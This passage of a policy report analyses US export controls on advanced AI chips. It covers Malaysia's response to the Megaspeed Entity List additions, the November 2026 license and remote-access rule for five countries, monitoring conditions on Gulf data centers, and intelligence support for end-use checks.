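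For violations of the act, Malaysian officers can search premises and seize goods and records, ordinarily with a warrant.

The authorities have little record so far of using these powers on AI chips. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) links to a report that police have been investigating an alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. That was a month before US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, so Malaysia had begun to act before the scandal broke. On November 19, 2026, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that local authorities would also review whether companies had re-exported chips brought into or through Malaysia, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law. The ministry described no seizures or prosecutions that month.

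### Seven names on the Entity List

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, says BIS added them because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion.

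| Company | Country in the BIS rule |
|---|---|
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia |
| MSFusion Sdn Bhd | Malaysia |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia |
| Megaspeed International Pte Ltd | Singapore |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Pte Ltd | Singapore |
| Swiftdata Pte Ltd | Singapore |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co Ltd | Thailand |

Two of the seven companies are Malaysian. The Star first reported three in *US imposes export restrictions on three M'sia-based entities* (2026), then a few hours later gave Miti's figure of two in *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). The higher count includes PT Megaspeed International, which the BIS rule lists under Malaysia. Tan reports that it is an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, and "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida) has no record of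 it as a company, data center operator or tenant in Malaysia. BIS may have had a Malaysian address for it, or may have made a mistake.

Apex is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would defend its rights by every legal means. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around US controls.

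The listing came 17 months after the June 2025 check. Until then, a Malaysian landlord who looked up Speedmatrix on the Entity List would have found nothing. BIS may have waited to protect the criminal investigation, but the delay weakens any complaint that Malaysian companies should have known better.

The listing should cut the companies off from new American chips, spare parts and equipment, but it does not remove the servers they already have. It also generally does not stop a Malaysian company from renting them a room and supplying electricity, because neither is an export.

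Within a day, Malaysia moved to close that gap. Mida said it would notify every data center operator and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. The headline of Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) describes this as an order. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes it as advice, as does Tan, and on November 30 Miti was still urging operators to avoid the companies. It was most likely advice, which an operator could ignore without breaking Malaysian law.

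At least one large operator followed the advice. DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Speedmatrix because of the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), published on December 3. An operator that hopes to buy or host American chips has good reason to follow the advice, whether or not it is legally binding.

### Can Malaysia do the officer's work?

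Malaysia says it will act against companies that break its laws and will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. It has not committed to enforcing US rules. Sim said that data center operators who want advanced US chips must also comply with US regulations, which leaves compliance with those regulations to the companies and Washington. This is a reasonable position for a country that trades heavily with both the United States and China. Malaysia has also had trouble finding out what the US rules require. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (*The Star*, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked for clarification of the new license requirement and how it affects data centers that serve third parties.

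Malaysia is better placed than any American officer to track shipments across its border. Its customs service can compare a company's imports with its exports, open containers and hold goods. Its police can enter a warehouse that a BIS officer could visit only by invitation. An American officer in Kuala Lumpur could not replace these powers, though one with good contacts might persuade the authorities to act sooner.

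Malaysia is less likely to find out who uses chips that stay in the country. Its permit rule does not cover their use, so a Malaysian inspector may have no legal reason to ask for a customer list. A BIS officer does have a reason and can make future chip supplies depend on the answer, though Speedmatrix has already lost access to those supplies.

The Malaysian agencies also have conflicting duties, much like the American trade officers who inspect gun importers. Miti both enforces the Strategic Trade Act and promotes investment, and Mida's main job is to attract investors, including data center companies. A thorough investigation might drive away business they worked to attract. But they also have a strong interest in keeping the industry's access to American chips, and BIS has threatened further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Their quick response to the listing suggests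 that this interest strongly influences them once Washington has acted. It is less certain that they would investigate a large investor before then.

The most useful arrangement would probably be a joint check like the one in Singapore, but at the data centers. BIS could obtain the serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, Malaysian customs could supply the import and export records, and Malaysian officers could get the inspectors into the buildings. The officer in Singapore could take part without moving to Kuala Lumpur. Adding a second officer for the region would help more than moving the current one, because there would be more time to organize such checks and make repeat visits.

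Such a check would be useful now for Speedmatrix's servers. If the company has to move them out of a DayOne building, they will be easiest to divert while in transit. Malaysian officers could record the serial numbers before the servers leave and confirm that the same ones arrive.

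## The November 2026 license rule for five countries

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so BIS can now check many of the buyers before the servers ship. A second control applies worldwide to chips for data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

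The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of the usual "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires the new term. The term does not change which chips need a license.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

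### Who needs a license

The requirement applies to whoever moves the chips. This is usually the exporter, but it can also be a distributor that re-exports servers from Taiwan, or a Thai company that sells its used servers to another Thai company. The requirement also covers chips that American companies design but have manufactured abroad, as Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) pointed out. Most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to American-made chips would have missed them.

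| Sale of advanced AI chips | Before the rule | Now |
|---|---|---|
| To an Indonesian company in Indonesia | Generally no license | License |
| To an American company's subsidiary in Thailand | Generally no license | No license, but the seller must report |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License | License |
| To a German data center with only European customers | Generally no license | Generally no license |
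| To a German data center that will rent a large number of chips to a Chinese company | Generally no license | License |

The Chinese subsidiary in the third row needed a license even before the new rule. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces that requirement to November 2023. That earlier requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it still applied in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. A front company with no visible Chinese parent could avoid it. The new requirement doesn't depend on who owns the buyer, so hiding the owner no longer removes the need for a license.

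Companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt in the five countries if the seller meets a reporting requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the report, not the buyer. The exemption should greatly reduce license applications, because American cloud companies run many of the large data centers in these countries. BIS gives up the chance to check the buyer in advance, but it learns where the chips went, and its agents can question the American parent company without asking a foreign government for permission.

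BIS will decide applications under the data center control case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. The requirement for the five countries, which is not an embargo, lets Washington approve or refuse each sale on its own security criteria, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026).

The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A quick procedure is useful because, if buying through Thailand becomes difficult, smugglers might set up a company in a country that chips can still be shipped to without a license. But the next country added will probably not have a resident BIS officer, because BIS has them in so few places.

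### The control on data centers

Chinese companies can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new control regulates the chips and still does not treat the rental as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. A data center that later takes on such a customer also needs a license, even though the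 chips have not moved, because US rules count a change in how an item is used as a transfer.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To get a chip's score, BIS multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is then

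12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. With the newer B200, which scores about 36,000, it takes only 333 chips, or 42 servers. Either group of servers would fit in one room of a large data center.

An operator can't avoid the control by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count as one if they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. A company with one site in Johor and another on the Indonesian island of Batam could exceed the threshold even if neither site does on its own.

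The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS argues that these do not pose the same security threat. Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that they face "future export restrictions".

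### Why renting is harder to monitor

Suppose a Thai company has 4,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a software company in Singapore. If the software company belongs to a Singaporean family, the arrangement needs no license under the data center control, but if it belongs to a group in Shenzhen, the Thai company is over the threshold. An inspector who visits the server room and samples the serial numbers can't tell which case applies, because every chip is present and genuine in both.

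To tell the cases apart, the inspector needs to know who the customers are and who owns them. Contracts name the customers, and company registers may name their owners, though a customer can hide its parent behind a nominee or another shell company. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, so the inspector can at least ask to see what the operator found. An operator with no file on a customer that rents 1,000 chips has a compliance problem even if the customer is honest.

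The inspector also has to find out how much each customer used, because renting 100 chips to a Chinese company is allowed. Data center software normally logs which machines it assigned to which account and for how long. The inspector can compare these logs with invoices, payments and the electricity bill. If the operator says half the chips stood idle all summer but the site drew close to full power, someone was probably using them.

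Network records are of limited use because they can show that somebody logged in from China, but the control depends on where that person's company has its headquarters. Anyone relying on login locations would wrongly suspect a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai and overlook a Chinese company's engineers in Singapore. The customer on the contract may also resell its computing power to another company, which only that customer's records would reveal.

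The exception for recommender systems adds another difficulty, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. To confirm that a Chinese customer stays within the exception, someone would have to examine what it runs. Operators often can't see what customers run, because customers insist on keeping their data and software private.

Much of this work doesn't require a visit. An analyst in Washington can read contracts and logs as well as an officer in Bangkok can, if the operator provides genuine copies. An officer on site can check a few log entries by asking to see the machines listed. But few BIS agents are trained to audit a cloud company, and an operator may refuse to share customer data because of local privacy law or its own contracts.

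### What a license adds to a check

For an unlicensed sale, BIS has to rely on the export declaration. But the exporter may know only the distributor, and the declaration arrives when the goods are about to leave or have left.

A license application gives BIS the name and address of the intended user while it can still refuse the export. This could have mattered in the Super Micro case if Company-1 was in one of the five countries. Under the new rule, the seller would have had to apply for a license first, and someone could have called the landlord about the company's allegedly false leases before the first server shipped. The company might still have passed that check, but it would have had to deceive BIS before each license was granted instead of months after delivery.

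BIS can also attach conditions, and a January 2026 rule on chips for China suggests what these might be. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, applicants must make certifications about independent testing of the chips in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's alert *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

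BIS could ask an applicant in Jakarta for similar assurances and require the data center to keep its usage logs and show them to an inspector. This would solve part of the problem with renting, because BIS has no general power to demand a foreign company's customer records. If the company broke a condition, BIS could act on the violation even if it couldn't prove that any chip went to China. The host government would still have to allow the inspector's visit.

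None of this applies to chips that were already in the five countries on November 19. The owners bought them without conditions and can keep using them as before unless the data center control covers them. But the owners now need a license to re-export the chips or transfer them to another user in the same country, unless the new user qualifies for the exemption for American companies.

### More checks, few inspectors

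Of the five countries, only Singapore has a resident export control officer. The rule therefore creates a need for pre-license checks in four countries where they are hard to complete within the 14-day limit. Even modest demand would exceed the 54 pre-license checks that BIS made worldwide in fiscal year 2025.

As an illustration, if the four countries produced 300 applications a year and BIS visited the buyer in one case out of five, it would need to do 60 pre-license checks a year. BIS would also want to revisit some of the sites after delivery and see whether licensees were keeping to their conditions, and its analysts would have to read the reports on sales to American companies.

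The Singapore officer could reach a buyer in Indonesia or Thailand within the 14 days, since Batam is about an hour away by ferry and Jakarta and Bangkok are around two hours away by plane. But the same person also has to cover Malaysia's many data centers.

Brazil, which no officer covers, is a harder case. The trip from Washington takes most of a day, and even a diplomat from the embassy in Brasília may have to travel far. Pecém, a northeastern port where developers are building a large data center, is more than 1,500 kilometers from Brasília.

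When BIS cannot arrange a visit in time, it must either decide on the documents alone, which makes it easier for a front company with good paperwork to get a license, or make the applicant wait, which mostly hurts honest buyers, who have customers expecting a data center to open. BIS could reduce both problems by saving its visits for new companies and unusually large orders. For example, the Brazilian government's planned purchase of a supercomputer, which Queiroz reports may need a license, probably doesn't need a visit beforehand.

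### Why these five?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) briefly justifies the rule by saying that the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which it elsewhere in the rule calls "unacceptable". *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, objects that BIS published no country-specific evidence and that being a trade or data center hub does not mean a country tolerates smuggling.

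For four of the five countries, part of the evidence may involve Megaspeed, which reportedly has companies in all four. BIS does not name Megaspeed as the reason for the rule, and it may have withheld details to protect the criminal investigation. That would be a good reason not to discuss particular companies, but a weaker reason to publish nothing about a country's record, such as how many checks there ended badly.

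Brazil fits this pattern least. None of the seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List that month is Brazilian, and Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, notes that no other Latin American country is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for not explaining the choice and suggests that the data center project at Pecém is the most likely reason. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance founded, plans to use the data center.

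If that guess is right, the requirement for Brazil lets BIS review chips that the data center control might not cover. TikTok's main product is a recommender system, so renting chips to run it could fall under the exception. A Brazilian company that buys the chips for the site still needs a license because they are going to Brazil, and BIS can then ask what else the chips will be used for. This motive is plausible, but BIS has not confirmed it.

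The rule's timing has also raised questions. BIS announced it days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over reports of, among other things, a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), President Trump was about to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced growing criticism over chip controls. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Haste might explain why the case for each country is so thin, though a hurried rule can still address a real problem.

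### Cost and enforceability

The burden of applying will fall mainly on local companies and other non-US companies. A Brazilian operator must wait for a license, while an American competitor in the same city can take delivery immediately. Brazil has been trying to attract private data centers with a tax incentive called Redata, and Queiroz expects the rule to affect those investments too. Some customers may turn to Chinese suppliers, which the United States would presumably consider a worse outcome. C-Level Folha reported the same month that Chinese AI was gaining ground in Brazil with government contracts and cloud prices 40% lower.

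Data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, even in countries where they need no license to buy chips. Exporters had reason to complain even before the rule. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the Commerce Department was making compliance more burdensome by stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

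Lawyers also question how far BIS's authority extends. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to what many see as a gap in BIS's powers. An operator could argue that the House would not have passed the bill if BIS already had those powers. BIS can answer that it is regulating the use of exported chips, as it has long done for other goods, rather than access itself.

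That answer is more convincing for new chips than for chips a data center bought years ago, when BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deals "significant but contestable" and advises companies to consider objecting during the comment period.

BIS defends the control as a "logical extension" of the existing ones, and on this point it has a good case. It already required a license to ship chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia. Without the new control, the same company could rent identical chips in another company's data center nearby and train the same model. BIS says it is concerned that such models could support weapons development, cyberattacks and espionage, and that risk does not depend on who owns the servers.

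Bureaucracy Times asks whether better enforcement of the old rules would have achieved more than new licenses. The question is reasonable for smuggling, because diverting servers to China was already illegal and a smuggler can also lie on a license application. Licenses help only if someone checks the applicant's claims. Better enforcement could not have been enough for renting, since most of it was legal.

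The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status under US export rules. Access for inspectors in China improved soon after BIS made a similar threat in 2022. If the new threat persuades Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to share customs records and arrange visits quickly, that cooperation could partly make up for the lack of export control officers. But the threat could also make a government reluctant to report diversion it finds, because BIS might use the report as evidence that the country had tolerated evasion.

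## Gulf data centers: monitoring written into the license

BIS can use a license to require a data center to report regularly on its own chips, which gives the bureau some information about sites its officers seldom visit. In November 2025 the United States attached such conditions to large chip sales to two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where BIS has an export control officer, and one in Saudi Arabia, where it has none.

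### Does the Dubai officer cover Saudi Arabia?

The export control officer in Dubai probably covers neighboring Saudi Arabia, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not confirmed this. The BIS page on the officer program does not define the officers' regions, but an officer in Dubai has covered the Seychelles, which are much farther away. Saudi Arabia may also get its own officer, since Riyadh was one of the five cities in the May 2026 vacancy notice.

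The largest planned data centers in the UAE are in Abu Dhabi, about an hour and a half by road from the export control officer in Dubai. That officer would need a flight and a second government's agreement to check a site in Riyadh.

### What the United States has approved

The United States had long opposed selling advanced chips directly to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf because it feared the technology would reach China, according to The American Bazaar. That changed in May 2025, when President Trump toured the region and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American firms, as Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi*.

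The Commerce Department gave the first big approvals on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth roughly $1 billion. The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit is on computing power and that a company could buy more chips if they were weaker.

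This was only a start for both companies. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times what it had just been allowed to buy. In October 2026 it announced a program with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, beginning in the last quarter of the year. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

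There is little public evidence about deliveries. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure as AMD Instinct systems* (2026) reports that servers with AMD's MI355X, an advanced chip that competes with Nvidia's, were running in Saudi Arabia by the end of August 2026 and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The Commerce Department does not appear to have published how many chips either company has received.

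### What a monitoring condition can contain

The only conditions the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives for the November 2025 approvals are "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS has published the full terms of its Data Center Validated End User program, which suggest what such requirements might look like.

BIS created the program in October 2024. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), a data center company applies once for approval, and exporters can then ship to its approved sites without a license for each sale. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application together. The company must describe its security and, unless the law prevents it, name its current and potential customers. Its government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe.

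An approved company reports to BIS twice a year on the chips it holds and when they arrived. Exporters have to send the company a written list of what they ship, so BIS can compare those lists with the company's reports. The company can use the chips only at approved sites. Moving them to another company, even one in the same country, requires separate permission.

The original rule also required a list of customers and a description of how each one used the computing power. BIS weakened this requirement in January 2025, when it split the program in two. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a "universal" approval covering many countries, while others could apply for a "national" approval covering one. Only the second group must now provide a customer list, and the semi-annual report no longer has to describe what customers do.

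The same revision added detailed guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces. The company has to account for its chips building by building, including any it lost, damaged or resold. It needs a guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and the server rooms cannot have windows. People who have worked for the Chinese government or military cannot have unescorted access. An outside assessor certifies the cybersecurity measures every year.

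A national approval also limits quantity. For the last quarter of 2026, the limit is about 4.27 billion units of total processing performance per company in each country. With an H100 at roughly 15,800 units, that is

4,272,750,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 270,000 chips.

Finally, the company agrees in advance to inspections. If it turned an inspector away, it would break that agreement and could lose its approval, and with it the quick supply of chips. BIS can seek the host government's consent to visits as part of that government's assurances.

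### A program without users

The program was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations on May 17, 2026, and the guidelines were still there in August. But in May the official list of approved users included no data centers, only a few companies in China and India with an older type of approval for other goods. BIS probably never approved a data center, though an approved one could be missing from the list, because a newly approved company can show exporters its letter from BIS before its address is added.

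Politics may explain why. The January 2025 revision was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip limits from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there would be no replacement, according to *BIS upgrades UAE export control status with AI chip access limited to* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis. BIS had also called the older approvals a "loophole" in August 2025, when it ended them for foreign-owned chip factories in China.

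The program is a useful model of what BIS can require. It isn't evidence that the requirements work, because BIS has published no inventory report or inspection result from an approved data center.

### The UAE no longer needs a license for many chips

On July 10, 2026, BIS went further for the UAE with a rule that lets UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a license, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do the same for their operations there. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license, though BIS intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

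BIS cannot attach license conditions to exports that do not need a license. The July rule does not require the approved companies to report inventories or accept inspections, and it does not limit how many chips they can buy. It also leaves the address column for G42 and Core42 blank, so the public text does not tie their chips to any site. BIS may have obtained promises privately, perhaps under the two governments' May 2025 agreement on AI.

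| | Data Center Validated End User | November 2025 approvals (G42, Humain) | July 2026 UAE rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Limited for national approvals | 35,000 GB300 equivalents each | No limit in the rule |
| Location of chips | Approved data centers | Not public | Anywhere in the UAE |
| Inventory reports | Twice a year | Some reporting, details not public | None in the rule |
| Customers | List required for national approvals | Not public | No list in the rule |
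| Inspection | Agreed in advance | Not public | No special right in the rule |

It is also unclear whether G42's conditions from November 2025 still apply. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, the conditions on a chip end once that chip no longer needs a license. If G42's license works the same way, G42's reporting duties may have ended in July.

BIS keeps some control. The July rule leaves in place the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users, so the November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies presumably applies to G42 too. The officer in Dubai can still ask to conduct post-shipment verifications, but not pre-license checks on the approved buyers' chip orders. BIS expects the whole change, which also covers goods other than chips, to reduce license applications by about 50 a year.

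The July rule made no similar change for Saudi Arabia, so Humain presumably still needs licenses. Saudi Arabia, which has no resident officer, therefore seems to have more monitoring on paper than the UAE, which does.

### Why a few large sites are easier to watch

Suppose 35,000 chips stand in one data center. An inspector who wants to test a random sample of 60 can do it in one building, with one inventory and one set of managers. Now suppose that 50 resellers hold 700 chips each. The same sample would on average lead to

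50 × (1 − 0.98^60) ≈ 35 companies.

The inspector would need an appointment with each of them, and some would already have sold the chips to somebody else.

Electricity records also make missing chips easier to detect at a large site. Humain's October plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, if all 84 megawatts are for those 27,000 chips. If a tenth of the chips went missing, the site would draw roughly 8 megawatts less at full load. The utility could notice that drop, although an operator could explain it as slack demand. At a reseller with 700 chips, losing a tenth would reduce the load by about 0.2 megawatts, which is easy to miss in the bill for a shared building.

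Large operators also have more to lose from smuggling. Humain wants hundreds of thousands more chips, so smuggling a few hundred would be a foolish risk for the company, though a corrupt employee might still find it worthwhile.

But size does not help much in establishing who uses the chips, because a large cloud company may have thousands of customers. Such a company may also be harder to punish. BIS could cut off a small reseller it found had broken its conditions without much fuss, but cutting off a company owned by an allied government would be a diplomatic decision.

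### What self-reporting leaves unchecked

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out that BIS's export records show total shipments over time, not what is on site today. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs either. A license condition requiring the company to report its inventory fills that gap, and it will expose a careless company whose figures do not match the exporter's. But the company that writes the inventory is also the one that might divert the chips, and it can match the exporter's records by falsely reporting that every chip is present.

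Reports also arrive late. Under the 2024 program, a server that disappeared on January 1 would first be missing from the June 30 inventory, which is due on July 15. By then it would have been gone for more than six months, even if the company reported honestly.

The outside assessor does not solve the problem either, because the published guidelines make the assessor responsible for certifying security standards, such as control over who can enter, and not for counting chips. BIS can audit the records and the buildings itself, but Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too costly to be routine and would reserve them for high-risk exports. A company's report is most useful when the company believes that an inspector may compare it with the racks, and an inspector has to fly in to do that in Saudi Arabia.

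### Trust and secrecy

The governments defend the sales mainly by pointing to their alliance. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, called it a "trusted and enduring partnership" after the November 2025 approval, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). In the July rule, BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and says its officer works closely with local authorities. It also acknowledges that smuggling networks could try to exploit the country's ports and airports.

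Some of the other reasons may be good ones for selling chips to an ally, but they don't show that the safeguards will keep the chips where they should be. BIS cites the UAE's military support and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It also says in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026) that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI projects with investment in American ones.

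Washington had earlier feared leaks to China, and the approvals came with no published evidence to dispel that fear. In November 2026, after the scandal at Nvidia, senior members of both parties in Congress pressed for stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, including the Chip Security Act. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honor its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to end-use checks. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expected the deals to hold because they rest on agreements between governments.

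Even supporters of the sales have brought up the secrecy of the security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States needs data centers in the Gulf to stay ahead of China in computing power, and its policy recommendations discuss making those requirements public.

People outside the governments and companies involved do not know how often G42 and Humain must report, whether they must list serial numbers, which customers they must refuse, or whether BIS can inspect their sites at short notice. The terms may not have been final when Commerce announced the approvals, because it said BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". BIS has not disclosed whether it has inspected either company since. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the conditions are stricter or weaker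 than those of the 2024 program, or whether the companies are meeting them.

US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, so the secrecy is not a sign that the terms are weak. Some of it is also sensible, because smugglers could use details such as guard schedules. But BIS published the full requirements of the 2024 program, including the response time for an alarm, without apparent harm. It will soon have an opportunity to do the same for G42 and Core42, whose license-free access expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep that access.

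## The AI Action Plan's proposal: intelligence to decide where to check

Under reporting conditions, BIS receives information only about buyers it has already approved. Smugglers' front companies haven't agreed to any such conditions, so BIS has to find them first. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed in its AI Action Plan that US intelligence agencies help BIS find them.

### The recommendation

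The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* devotes three sentences to the proposal. The Commerce Department would lead a new effort with officials from US intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. They would follow developments in AI hardware closely enough to cover every country or region where smugglers might be diverting chips. The government could then use what they learn to make more end-use checks in high-risk countries, especially those without a resident export control officer.

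The White House announced the plan on July 23. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* called the chapter containing this proposal as important as the rest of the plan but "somewhat overlooked". The proposal has no budget, deadline or target number of checks. It also refers only to countries and regions, while an inspector needs an address. Even if inspectors know that chips leak through Malaysia, they still have to choose among 55 operating data centers and an unknown number of warehouses.

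### What has happened since

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expected the government to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The twelve months ended in July 2026, and Commerce does not appear to have announced the new effort. Much of the work would be classified, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing has happened. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, but Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024, before the plan existed.

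In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce asking it to share information with Malaysia and help the country screen the owners of new data center companies for links to the Chinese Communist Party (Cotton 2025). The letter cites the Action Plan, though mainly for its separate proposal to verify the location of chips.

Congress sets rules for the intelligence agencies in an annual authorization act. It passed the act for fiscal year 2026 as a division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the next one, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full Senate in May 2026, and it is still a bill.

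Several provisions of the bill could affect BIS, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 609 would clarify that the Director of National Intelligence can share intelligence with other federal agencies. That could settle a legal doubt, but it would not require anyone to share intelligence with BIS. Section 606 would create a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. Counterintelligence normally means protecting an agency from foreign spies, so the office would probably make it safer to share secrets with Commerce but not supply BIS with leads.

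Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks of granting a license to export AI technology at least 90 days before Commerce grants it. If this applied to every license, it would add about three months to each licensed chip sale in Malaysia or Brazil. It would also give BIS far more than the current 14 days to visit the buyer, if BIS changed its own deadline. The analysis would go to the president and the congressional intelligence committees, but the committee's summary does not list BIS as a recipient. None of the three sections would direct the intelligence agencies to help choose end-use checks.

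### From a country to a building

The intelligence agencies and BIS can draw on many kinds of information, some specific enough to identify the site to inspect and others only the country.

| Source | Usually narrows the search to | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs totals | A country | Two countries' figures for the same trade do not match | Who shipped the goods |
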